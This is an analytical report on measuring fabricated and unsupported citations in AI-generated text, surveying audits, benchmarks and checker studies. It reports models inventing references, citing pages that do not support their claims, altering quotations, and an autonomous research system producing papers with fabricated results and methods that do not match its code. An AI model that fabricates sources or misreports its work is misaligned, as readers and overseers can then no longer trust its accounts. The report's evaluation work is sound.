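Checking by hand can also show that a citation with the wrong title refers to a real paper. One IJCAI paper cites "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR" by Kenny and Keane, and neither Google Scholar nor DBLP returns anything for it. Kenny and Keane did publish a paper on that subject at that venue, under a much longer title that spells out both abbreviations, so a reader could eventually find it. By contrast, a USENIX Security paper cites an article called "Heimdallr" from a 2021 conference, and Xu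 and colleagues searched the complete proceedings without finding it. A paper's absence from the volume it supposedly appeared in is stronger evidence that it doesn't exist than another empty search.

### How common invalid references are

Published figures for nonexistent references range from a few thousandths of a percent to 95%. They can all be right, because they differ in whether they are shares of references or of papers, and in whether they describe raw model output or texts that people have edited and submitted.

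The largest biomedical audit appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues examined open-access papers in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles, from January 2023 to February 2026. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) gives the audit's exact counts.

| Study | Counted out of | Result |
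|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 13 models | 331,809 generated references | 14% to 95% invalid, depending on the model |
| Xu and colleagues, conferences, 2020–2025 | 56,381 papers | 1.07% with at least one invalid reference |
| The same papers | 2,199,409 references | 0.034% invalid |
| Zhao and colleagues, arXiv, August 2025 | References | 0.39% hallucinated (estimate) |
| Topaz and colleagues, 2023 to early 2026 | 2,471,758 papers | 0.11% with at least one fabricated reference |
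| The same papers | 97.1 million references | 0.004% fabricated |

The figures for the 13 models come from tests in which Xu and colleagues asked for exactly 10, 20 or 30 references on a topic and forbade an empty answer. A model that knew only six suitable papers therefore had to make up the rest or break the instructions. DeepSeek did best (14%) and Hunyuan worst (95%), with GPT-5 at 51%. The average was 29% for language processing but 80% for digital libraries. Switching on web search and step-by-step reasoning made no consistent difference, but Xu and colleagues reached the models through an intermediary and may not have activated their full search tools. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are better evidence that models vary widely than of how current models perform.

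The share of the conference papers with an invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. So invalid references were already appearing before language models could have written them. Authors copied each other's mistakes, and 77% of the 30 reviewers surveyed by Xu and colleagues said they did not check references thoroughly. The 2025 increase might be due to models, but the data can't establish the cause.

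Zhao and colleagues measured the share of references without a match in four collections before language models came into wide use, and treated it as the normal rate of typos and indexing gaps. They attributed only the excess over that baseline to hallucination. For example, if 1% of references had no match before 2023 and 1.4% have none now (invented figures), they would attribute 0.4 percentage points to hallucination. Because the method doesn't identify which references are hallucinated, it avoids accusing an author who cites an obscure but real source of inventing it.

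On this basis, Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. Their data ended in August, and the total assumes the trend continued through December. By August, the excess of unmatched references was 0.39% of all references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology preprints), 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in the social sciences and law. Anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate the estimate. But the excess was larger in subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of language model use, which supports the explanation that language models caused it.

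The Lancet audit counted individual fabrications instead. Topaz and colleagues' program compared each reference with the record behind its identifier and, if the titles didn't match, searched four databases for the cited title. It classified a reference as fabricated only if none of the databases had the title. It recorded a real title with a wrong identifier as an error. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the program's precision was 91%, so about one flag in eleven was wrong.

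The audit's best-known figure is a more than twelvefold rise in fake citations, from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports this as a rate of citations, which is easy to mistake for the rate of affected papers. Some papers had several fake citations, so the rate of affected papers was lower. In early 2026 there were 56.9 fake citations per 10,000 papers, but only 36 per 10,000 papers, or one in 277, had any.

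Both studies covered PubMed Central, but Zhao and colleagues' rate of fabricated references is about twenty times the audit's. Theirs is 0.27% of references, while the audit's rate at the end of 2025 works out to about 0.013%, given an average of 39 checked references per paper. The audit's rate is probably lower because it checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which excluded 23% of them. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the audit could include it only if the reference gave a false identifier or another paper's. The audit's count is probably a large underestimate of all fabricated references, while Zhao and colleagues' figure may include some real papers that are hard to find.

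Both studies found that fabricated references are spread thinly across papers. According to CIDRAP, 91% of the affected papers in the Lancet audit had only one or two. Spot checks often miss them. If one of 40 references is invented and an evaluator looks up ten at random, the chance of catching it is 25%. An evaluator has to check the whole list to be sure that a text contains no invented references.

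### What a passed check leaves unknown

Even a reference that passes the check may not lead to a paper. A 2024 USENIX Security paper cites an article on using thermal maps to detect tampered hardware. Google Scholar has an entry for it, but only because other papers cite it. Xu and colleagues found no such article in the journal's archive, and the volume and page numbers don't fit the journal. They suspect it is an internal or restricted document and classed it as untraceable.

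Zhao and colleagues would probably have accepted that reference, because they count a work as real if several papers consistently cite the same title. This rule keeps genuine works that no database lists from being marked as fake, but it also lets a fabrication through once enough authors have copied it. Entries that exist only as citations have increased steeply since 2024, so repeated citation is becoming weaker evidence that a work exists. Appearing in a published paper doesn't prove that a reference is real either, since Zhao and colleagues found that 85% of the hallucinated references in bioRxiv preprints were still there in the journal versions.

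A list of real papers can also be a poor selection. In papers that contained unmatched references, Zhao and colleagues found that even the valid references leaned more towards prolific and highly cited authors than did the references in comparison papers matched by field, date and number of references. An existence check would pass all of those valid references and can't show which relevant papers a model left out.

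CiteVerifier, CiteCheck and CiteAudit do not test whether a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. Zhao and colleagues think that citing a real paper for a claim it doesn't support is more common than citing an invented paper, and harder to detect. In the invented paragraph about batteries, the false claim about storage cites a real paper on charging speed. That reference passes every check described here if its title, authors and year are correct.

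## Checking that the cited source supports the claim

To catch the false claim about battery storage, somebody has to open the paper on charging speed and look for anything it reports about storage. A check of citation support does this for every citation, in four steps:

1. Split the text into claims.
2. Attach each citation to the sentences it covers.
3. Retrieve the cited source.
4. Decide whether the source supports the claim.

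### How the choices at each step change the result

Evaluators split texts into claims in different ways. Wang and colleagues, who built AutoSurvey, treat each sentence with a citation as a claim and ignore the rest. *DeepTRACE*, an audit of AI search services and research tools by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, uses a model to break each answer into statements and label those that don't help answer the question, such as "That's a great question!". The method affects the score when a sentence contains two claims. Suppose a sentence says that fast charging heats a battery and shortens its life, but the cited paper supports only the first claim. The sentence fails if evaluators check it as a whole, but scores one out of two if they split it.

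Writers often put a single citation at the end of a passage, and it may not be clear how much of the passage the citation covers. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) also apply the citation to all the preceding sentences in the passage that have none of their own. If the source supports only the last of three sentences, this rule gives one supported claim out of three, whereas checking only the sentence with the citation gives one out of one.

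A checker may be unable to retrieve a source that exists. DeepTRACE's web page extraction tool returned an error for about 15% of links, because the page was missing or behind a paywall, and the researchers left those sources out of their calculations. Scientific articles can be harder to reach. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked AI tools to find 102 known articles that mention a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. After the researchers logged in to their university library, the number of articles found rose from 42 to 82 for one tool and from 15 to 79 for another. Before the login, the second tool found none of the 11 articles in American Meteorological Society journals, which are free to read after a year, because the society's website blocked its automated requests. A checker without library access may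 therefore have to rely on abstracts, which omit most of what a paper reports.

The retrieved paper may also differ from the one the model cited. AutoSurvey takes each title the model writes and replaces it with the closest title in a database of 530,000 papers. Every reference in the survey therefore exists, but an invented title may be replaced with that of a real paper the model has never seen. When Wang and colleagues removed the step that gives the model papers to work from, the share of supported claims fell from about 82% to 60%.

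Finally, the checker decides whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Wang and colleagues read 100 claims that their checker had rejected and sorted them by type of error. In 51, the survey stretched a paper's finding to a broader context. In 39, the citation didn't fit the claim. For example, one survey cited a paper for the EU's data protection law, but the paper only mentioned the law in passing. The other 10 misrepresented what the paper reported. None of these categories covers claims that the checker wrongly rejected, so the counts are better evidence of how citations fail than of how accurate the checker was.

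A source can support a claim and still be weak evidence for it. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, lists adequacy as a separate question, after whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. Adequacy depends on factors such as the study's design, its age and the people it examined. The measures described here do not cover adequacy.

### Citation recall and citation precision

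AutoSurvey's two measures start from a yes-or-no decision. For a claim c that cites a group of papers R, let h(c, R) be 1 if the papers together support the claim and 0 if they don't. Then:

citation recall = claims with h(c, R) = 1 ÷ all claims

citation precision = citations that count ÷ all citations

A citation of a paper r counts only if the whole group supports the claim and at least one of these conditions also holds:

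- The paper supports the claim alone, so h(c, {r}) = 1.
- The other papers in the group don't support the claim without it, so h(c, R without r) = 0.

Recall measures how many claims have support, and precision measures how many citations contribute to that support. *InsightRAG* (2026), which describes another system for writing surveys, uses nearly the same definitions.

In this invented example, a five-sentence survey cites five papers, P1 to P5.

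| Sentence | Cites | What the papers support | Claim supported | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P1 | P1 supports the sentence | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | P1, P2 | P1 supports the sentence, P2 is off topic | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| 3 | P3, P4 | Each paper supports half of the sentence | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| 4 | P5 | P5 doesn't support the sentence | No | 0 of 1 |
| 5 | Nothing | – | Not counted | – |
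| **Result** | | | **Recall: 3 of 4 (75%)** | **Precision: 4 of 6 (67%)** |

Sentence 5 has no citation, so AutoSurvey's rule does not count it. Counting it as unsupported would lower recall to 60%. The rule also rewards leaving out citations. If the writer deletes the citation from sentence 4, recall rises to 100% and precision to 80%, although the text is no better supported.

### The same names for a different measure

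As mentioned earlier, Zhao and colleagues use "citation recall" in *SurveyEval* for overlap with a human-written survey's reference list. Their "citation precision" is a measure of overlap too. The two formulas are:

overlap recall = papers in both lists ÷ papers in the human list

overlap precision = papers in both lists ÷ papers in the generated list

*SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026) presents the same calculation under the heading "citation quality".

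Suppose a human-written survey on the same topic cites eight papers, including P1, P2 and P5 but not P3 or P4. The generated survey has an overlap recall of 3 out of 8 (38%) and an overlap precision of 3 out of 5 (60%). These figures count P2 and P5 as correct, although neither supports the sentence that cites it, and P3 and P4 as wrong, although sentence 3 depends on them. If the writer corrected sentence 4 to match what P5 reports, recall and precision as AutoSurvey defines them would rise from 75% to 100% and from 67% to 83%, but neither overlap figure would change.

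"Citation accuracy" also has more than one meaning. Su and colleagues use it for a measure of whether a paper supports the sentence and suits both the survey's topic and the section that cites it. In DeepTRACE, it is the share of citations whose source supports the statement by itself. Under this definition, P3 and P4 would both fail, and the example would score 2 out of 6 (33%) instead of 67%.

One survey-writing system, SurveyX, has three very different pairs of published results under the same two names.

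| Published in | What the names mean | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurveyX's own paper | Support | 85.2% | 78.1% |
| SurveyEval | Overlap with a human reference list | 76.9% | 75.1% |
| DeepSurvey | Support | 19.4% | 12.5% |

*SurveyX* (2025) reported slightly higher precision for its system than for human experts. *DeepSurvey* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used AutoSurvey's definitions but changed almost everything else. MiMo-V2.5 wrote the surveys, checked the citations and graded the text, and some of the topics came from fields such as biology and psychology. AutoSurvey's recall was 44% and its precision 34% in this study, down from about 82% and 77% in Wang and colleagues' paper. A support rate depends on the writing model, the checker and the topics as well as the system, so results from different studies can't be used to rank systems even when the definitions match.

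### Fourteen models that write cited reports

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers, May 2026) shows most clearly that a citation can look sound without supporting its claim. The team had 14 models search the web and write reports with links to their sources. The paper describes 130 queries from DeepResearch Bench, a collection of research tasks, and BrowseComp, a collection of questions that are hard to answer by browsing.

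A program identified the citations from the formatting of each report, paired them with sentences and downloaded the linked pages. Each pair then went through three tests:

- **Link works:** the program could open the page.
- **Relevant content:** a model decided whether the page was about the same topic as the claim.
- **Fact check:** a model decided whether the page supported the facts, numbers and dates in the claim.

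Despite its name, the last test measures citation support and not factual truth, because it compares the claim only with the cited page.

| Model | Queries with a cited report | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 99% | 90% | 59% |
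| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Codex | 100% | 97% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 99% | 88% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| Pixtral Large (open) | 17% | 100% | 65% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 30% | 81% | 61% | 34% |
| OSS-120B (open) | 40% | 84% | 69% | 24% |

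For the 11 frontier models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of claims. A reader who opens a few links and sees on-topic pages would therefore notice little wrong. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points lower than Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points lower than GPT-5.2.

OpenAI's models cited the most sources and had support rates of 39% to 59%, while Anthropic's ranged from 52% to 77%. Onweller and colleagues suggest a model that cites more sources has to combine more passages and so confuses them more often. The companies' models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that citing more sources causes errors.

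### Search depth

Onweller and colleagues tested the idea more directly by changing how much two models could search. They limited each model to between 2 and 150 tool calls, each of which is a request to an outside program, such as a web search. The table shows the share of claims that the cited pages supported.

| Maximum tool calls | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
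| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 46% | 43% | 38% | 35% | 37% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 74% | 69% | 61% | 62% | 59% | 58% |

More searching made the models more likely to cite pages for claims the pages did not support. Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, although at every search depth more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were relevant. Onweller and colleagues call this effect information overload.

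GPT-5.4's score fell 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, 9 points between 10 and 100, and 20 points between 100 and 150. It scored 48% in the main test, higher than at any depth from 10 calls upwards in this one, so the queries and settings must also affect the score.

The paper doesn't give the number of claims behind each percentage. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 could all come from fewer than 50 claims at each depth, though they would also fit larger totals. With 40 claims, the 95% confidence interval around 58% would run from about 43% to 73%, which includes the model's results at 30 to 100 calls. The evidence for a decline is therefore stronger for GPT-5.4 than for Claude Opus 4.6, and two models are too few to establish a general rule.

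### Why the support rates may be too low

*Cited but Not Verified* uses a strict support test, which gives a claim 0 if the cited page contradicts it, if the page doesn't contain the facts, or if the checker is uncertain. A support rate of 48% therefore doesn't mean that 52% of claims are false, or that the cited pages contradict them. In Ahmed and colleagues' audit of clinical text, nearly all the claims without direct support went beyond the abstract but didn't contradict it.

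The rule for citations at the end of a passage can also lower the rate, because some of the earlier sentences may be the model's own reasoning. The rule may also contribute to the effect of search depth. If a model writes longer passages per citation after more searching, the rule will attach more sentences to each page, and more of them will fail the check even if the model cites just as carefully.

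For the relevance test, the checker received only the first 5,000 characters of each page. Onweller and colleagues don't mention a limit for the support test. If it had the same limit, claims based on later parts of a page would fail, and in a scientific article those parts usually include the results.

The checker's errors are hard to estimate, so the support rates could be too high or too low. Onweller and colleagues adjusted the checker after reading 50 to 100 of its decisions, but they don't name the model it uses or report how often it agreed with people.

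The number of queries is also uncertain. A model that received 130 queries could not have a success rate of 83.3% or 96.7%, because no whole number of successes gives those percentages. All the success rates are possible with 30 queries, or a multiple of 30. If each model received 30, Pixtral Large's 51% comes from only five reports.

These features affected all 14 models, so they don't explain the differences between models. They also can't easily explain the large gap between GPT-5.4's scores for relevance (94%) and support (48%). But the queries covered general topics and the sources were web pages, so the percentages are not estimates for literature surveys.

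### Medical answers and AI search services

Earlier tests of other systems found that many citations don't support their claims. Wu and colleagues (2025) examined the sources that seven models cited for medical statements. According to Al Kalbani and colleagues' description of that study, between 50% and 90% of the responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

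The figures for responses are higher partly because a single unsupported statement makes the whole response count as not fully supported. If 30% of statements lack support and the errors are independent, a response with three statements has a 66% chance of containing at least one unsupported statement (1 − 0.7³). Evaluators should therefore report whether a percentage refers to statements or responses.

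DeepTRACE covered nine public search and research services as they worked in August 2025. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues gave each service 303 questions, of which 168 were on debated issues and 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. They then built two grids for each answer, with a row for every statement and a column for every listed source. A mark in the citation grid means that the statement cites the source, and a mark in the support grid means that the source supports the statement. The grids yield two measures:

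citation accuracy = pairs marked in both grids ÷ pairs marked in the citation grid

citation thoroughness = pairs marked in both grids ÷ pairs marked in the support grid

In the paper's worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, so accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The support grid has ten marks, so thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%. Thoroughness can be low because the answer didn't cite a suitable source from the list where it would have helped.

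Accuracy for the research tools ranged from 39% for one of You.com's two tools to 79% for GPT-5's Deep Research mode. That You.com tool listed an average of 199 sources per answer and had a thoroughness of 97%, so it cited nearly every source that supported a statement, along with many that didn't. A GPT-5 model filled in the support grid, so the checker was related to the highest-scoring tool. Its decisions correlated at 0.62 with those of human annotators on 100 items, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues describe as moderate agreement.

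Some of DeepTRACE's figures are doubtful. The audit reports that 58% of the citations by Perplexity's research tool were accurate, but that 97.5% of its relevant statements had no support in any of the listed sources. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements that the model had labelled irrelevant to the question. The paper also gives Gemini's accuracy as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another. The audit is good evidence that unsupported citations were common across these services, but weaker evidence for the exact rate for any one service.

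### Exact quotations and misread articles

Al Kalbani and colleagues tested more recent models on 102 scientific articles that use the term "Spanish plume". They gave all the articles to Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol), Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) and NotebookLM (Gemini 3.5). Each tool had to build a table with one row per article, giving a supporting quotation and describing how the article used the term. A published review had already classified 18 of the articles as discussing the Spanish plume in substance and 84 as mentioning it in passing.

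| Tool | Quotations that matched the article word for word | Substantial articles recognised | Passing mentions classified as substantial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 100 of 100 | 18 of 18 | 66 of 84 (79%) |
| NotebookLM | 94 of 101 | 18 of 18 | 65 of 84 (77%) |
| Claude Code | 101 of 101 | 18 of 18 | 34 of 84 (40%) |

The tools copied text far more reliably than they judged its role in the article. After correcting for chance, Codex and NotebookLM barely agreed with the review (Cohen's kappa of 0.09), and Claude Code agreed only somewhat more (0.34). Treating a passing mention as a discussion is the same mistake as citing a paper for the EU data protection law just because it mentions the law.

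This test doesn't produce a support rate, and it covers only one term in one field. The people who classified the articles also had to decide where a passing mention becomes a substantial one, and the study counts any disagreement with them as an error. But borderline cases alone can't explain a misclassification rate of 40% or more.

The tools also wrote a survey of the articles, and the errors in it were harder to find. NotebookLM's survey contained two direct quotations, both faulty. It attributed one to a 2024 article that doesn't contain the sentence, which came from a referee's comment on the manuscript. An existence check would have passed that reference because the article is real.

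Some claims can't be checked against one source at a time. One survey asserted "absolute consensus" on a point, although the instructions forbade calling anything a consensus unless the sources showed one. Every cited article might agree with the point, but the claim of consensus also depends on articles the survey left out.

### How a model decides to attach a citation

A model may cite a source without having taken the information from it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) distinguishes *correctness*, meaning the source supports the claim, from *faithfulness*, meaning the model used the source to produce the claim. If a model remembers a fact from training and then cites a page that happens to confirm it, the citation is correct but unfaithful.

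They studied the decision inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The model answered each question twice, once with a sentence that contained the answer and once with an unrelated sentence. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant sentence was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." They instructed the model to cite the sentence only if it was relevant.

The researchers then used *activation patching*. They copied some of the model's internal values from one run into the other and measured how this changed the relative probability of opening a citation bracket versus ending the sentence with a full stop. If copying a value restores a missing citation or removes an existing one, that value influences whether the model adds a citation.

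The question was identical in both runs, but changing the model's internal values at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. These values apparently encoded that the same name had appeared in the document. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most influential. This suggests that the model cited the document largely because a name in it matched one in the question, and that citing was at least partly separate from producing the answer.

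Many parts of the network contributed to the decision. When van Dort and Heuss strengthened the most important ones by 20%, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed. Weakening a similar set removed 9 of 13 unjustified citations. On harder questions that required several documents, strengthening the important parts raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

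If models match names, that would help explain why they cite relevant pages that don't support their claims, since a page about the right drug or battery may lack the particular fact. But the experiment doesn't establish this, because the unrelated sentences were about different subjects and matching names was enough to do the task well. A harder test would use a sentence about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital. The study also covered only one small model and mostly single-fact questions, and larger models may work differently.

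A support check compares only the finished claim with the source, so it can't detect unfaithful citations, in which the model attaches a source to a claim it wrote from memory. Correctness, meaning that the source supports the claim, is what matters to an evaluator who wants to know whether readers can verify a text. Faithfulness matters for predicting the model's future behavior, since a model that attaches sources to facts it remembers will also attach them to facts it remembers wrongly.

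### Using a model as the checker

Language models overlook many false references when they see only the text, but they can check citations if they also receive the source. They can then compare the claim with the source, and their verdict can change when the source changes. Kumar and colleagues' judges, for example, became much more accurate once they had the source.

The evaluator can also verify part of the checker's work by asking it to quote the passage that supports each claim, then using a simple program to search the source for the quotation. Al Kalbani and colleagues checked every quotation in the tools' tables this way and found the seven that NotebookLM had altered. The search catches invented passages, but as the misread articles show, a quotation can match the source without supporting the claim.

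The checker can still fill gaps from memory and accept a true claim that the source doesn't contain. An evaluator can test for this by pairing well-known facts with unrelated pages and counting how many the checker accepts. Giving the checker the full article and using a model unrelated to the one that wrote the text also help. If people review a sample of both accepted and rejected claims, the evaluator can correct the support rate for the checker's errors.

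Even a perfect checker would pass a claim that repeats an error from its source. One of the surveys in Al Kalbani and colleagues' study described the Spanish plume as a warm, moist layer of air. Several of the 102 articles do too, but the original 1968 definition is of warm, dry air above a moist layer.

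## Checking whether claims are true and whether the checker is right

Sources can also go out of date. SciFact, a collection of labelled scientific claims, marks as true the claim that ADHD medication does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults, because a paper's abstract supports it. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) points to later studies with longer follow-up that reported a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. A careful writer would now qualify the claim, though the later studies don't refute it outright because they cover a wider range of conditions.

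For this reason, Huang and colleagues count a claim as supported only if sources back every part of it and no equally credible source contradicts any part. A checker who applies this rule has to look beyond the cited paper.

A citation check also skips claims without citations, such as the statement in the battery paragraph that lithium-ion batteries went on sale in 1991. When a paper reports a new experiment, no earlier publication can confirm the result, so the checker needs the code, logs and data.

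### Claims without a citation of their own

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) evaluates research reports on 50 tasks in 13 subjects. Its checker, GPT-5-mini, splits each report into claims and sorts them into six types.

| Type | Claim | Compared with a source |
|---|---|---|
| A | Has its own citation | Yes |
| B | Relies on a citation elsewhere in the same section | Yes |
| C | Relies on a citation in an earlier section | Yes |
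| D | Introduces or summarises other parts of the report | No |
| E | Needs no citation, such as common knowledge | No |
| F | Needs a source but has none | No |

For types B and C, the model identifies the earlier sentence that the claim depends on and uses that sentence's citations. For example, if a report cites a paper for the efficiency of layered solar cells and later attributes that efficiency to the layers without a citation, the checker compares the later statement with the same paper.

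The checker doesn't look for evidence about type F claims, such as "These panels can last for 50 years without degradation." These claims lower a separate score, which measures the share of claims with a source, but harmless claims of types D and E lower it too.

DEER's "claim factuality" is the share of type A, B and C claims that their sources support, which is not the same as the share that are true. The broader information integrity score also depends on citations. GPT-5.2's integrity score rose from 2.1 to 5.6 out of 10 when the model could search the web, but part of that rise came from having sources to cite, whether or not more of its claims were true.

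Han and colleagues tested the checker on 100 claims, of which two people had classed 82 as supported and only 5 as unsupported. The checker's accuracy was 77%, whereas a program that accepted all 87 of these would have scored 94%. On a second set, which included claims with reversed meanings or altered numbers, accuracy was 88.5%. Such changes may be easier to spot than the errors a model makes naturally, and five natural errors are too few to show how well the checker catches them.

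### Searching for evidence beyond the citations

*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that picks out statements with checkable details, such as numbers, dates and names, whether or not they have citations. It searches the web for evidence and labels each statement right, wrong or unknown. The score is the share of all statements that it labels right.

The checker assessed 100 reports from each of nine commercial systems. Manus had the highest score, 82.3%. The remaining 17.7% were not all errors, because they included statements for which the checker found too little evidence. But Manus had the second-lowest quality grade of the nine, 5.95 out of 10.

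A checker that searches for evidence can use only what it finds. In July and August 2026, Al Kalbani and colleagues had five AI tools search for their 102 articles on the Spanish plume. Together, the tools found 57, including 78% of the articles published from 2020 onwards but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. A checker with the same access could easily miss older evidence against a claim.

Two experts in the field then scored the surveys that three tools had written from the full set of articles, without knowing which tool wrote each one. Average scores for truthfulness ranged from 3.6 to 4.3 out of 5. The experts also found errors that no citation check would catch. One survey abbreviated "capping inversion" as CIN, which stands for a different quantity, and another described a warm conveyor belt, a current of warm air, as bringing cooler air.

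The experts gave the same score in only 24% of their 150 pairs of ratings and differed by more than one point in 33%. One of them had led the published review that served as the benchmark. Their specific corrections are therefore more useful than their average scores, because another reader can check them, for example by looking up what CIN means.

### Papers compared with their own code and logs

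*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses a research question, runs experiments and writes a paper without human help. In its first public run, the system produced 166 short papers on artificial intelligence in 417 hours, at a cost of about $186,000. It kept the code, logs and results for each paper.

Volunteers wrote 282 reviews of 140 of these papers and had to compare each manuscript with its files. The instructions separated integrity violations from ordinary weaknesses. For example, describing one model in the paper while the code runs another is a violation, but misspelling an author's name in a real reference is not.

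The reviewers recorded violations in 47 reviews (16.7%), which covered 39 papers (27.9%). The system had already compared the numbers in its drafts with the saved results, but this did not prevent the violations. A language model sorted the reviewers' comments by type of problem.

| Problem | Reviews that mention it | Of these, reviews that record a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed experimental design, such as an unfair comparison | 64 | 22 |
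| Contradictory statements or numbers | 37 | 19 |
| Vague or overconfident language | 31 | 4 |
| Methods or baselines that don't exist or don't match the code | 22 | 20 |
| Fabricated or untraceable results | 21 | 16 |
| Invented or misused references | 16 | 13 |
| Errors in mathematics or logic | 7 | 3 |
| False claims of novelty | 5 | 1 |

The last column counts reviews that recorded any violation, so the violation may concern a different problem from the one in that row. In total, 44% of reviews mentioned at least one of these problems.

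The study can't establish Tang and colleagues' conclusion that the reviewers reliably caught the most serious failures, because nobody knows how many failures the reviewers missed. Planting known errors in some of the papers would have provided an estimate. A third of the reviewed papers had only one reviewer, so more reviews would probably have raised the share of papers with a recorded violation. The reviewers were also not fully independent, since two of the system's developers were among them.

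Violations appeared in 43.5% of the reviews that gave a paper 0 out of 10, but in 2% of those that gave a 6, the highest mark any paper received. The reviewers had seen the code and logs before choosing a mark, so a violation could itself have lowered the mark. The difference therefore doesn't show that a reader could have spotted the violations from the quality of the paper.

An automated reviewer gave FARS papers an average score of 5.00, while human reviewers gave them 3.23. Yet it gave only 1.8% of papers a 6 or more, compared with 11.4% for the human reviewers, so its scores were closer together. The 11.4% is uncertain because 14 of the 16 papers with an average of 6 had only one reviewer. The difference in averages can't be attributed to integrity problems alone, because the human reviewers criticised the experiments in 93% of their reviews, often for using too few datasets.

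Comparing a paper with its files shows whether the paper accurately reports what the system did, but an accurately reported experiment can still be too narrow to support the paper's conclusion.

### Specialists working without help

Researchers usually test an automated checker against human verdicts, so errors in those verdicts distort the result. Huang and colleagues measured how accurate specialists' verdicts are. They asked doctoral students who had published in the relevant area to propose research questions. AI systems wrote reports on these questions, and each student chose three reports to check.

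The claims included 143 with known answers. The researchers had introduced an error into 120 of these, such as a misattributed citation or a reversal of cause and effect. The other 23 were narrow claims that the researchers had confirmed against the cited source. The students knew that some claims were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on them.

Without AI verdicts, the students judged 87 of the 143 test claims correctly (60.8%). Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because only 23 were sound. The students made 56 errors, so even if they wrongly rejected all 23 sound claims, they must have accepted at least 33 false ones. After learning how the researchers had made the claims, the students agreed with 99.3% of the answer key, so errors in the key can't explain the result.

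The test contained far more false claims than an ordinary report would. In the test, 84% of claims were unsupported, compared with 27% of the claims in the collection without a planted error. The specialists' 60.8% accuracy is therefore not an estimate of how they would do on a typical report, but it does show that they can overlook many false claims even in their own field. A report may contain hundreds of claims, and a hard one can take hours to check.

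### Letting a checker dispute the labels

Huang and colleagues then treated the students' verdicts as labels that a checker could challenge:

1. The checker examines each claim and gives its own verdict.
2. If it disagrees with the current label, it submits its evidence and reasoning.
3. The specialist compares this with the case for the current label and decides whether to change it.
4. The researchers update the labels and only then score the checker.

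The specialists went through three rounds with increasingly capable checkers, which they knew could be wrong. The specialists' accuracy on the test claims rose from 60.8% to about 80%, then 86%, and finally 90.9%. The next table shows the results of the first round, with the published percentages converted to counts.

| Specialist's first verdict | Checker's verdict | Claims | Specialist right afterwards |
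|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **143** | **115** |

The specialists accepted most of the correct challenges and resisted most of the wrong ones. The study had no group that rechecked the claims without the checker, so some of the improvement could come from taking a second look. But the specialists corrected none of the 16 claims that they and the checker had both gotten wrong, which suggests that the checker's evidence mattered more than the extra time.

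Those 16 claims also show a weakness of the procedure. A dispute begins only when the checker disagrees with the label, so an error that both share can go unnoticed. If a checker often makes the same persuasive mistake, specialists may accept it as a correction, and the checker then scores better because the labels contain its error.

DeepFact-Eval, the checker that Huang and colleagues built, reached 83.4% accuracy with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. Both versions had helped to revise the labels used to score them, which affects how to interpret these figures.

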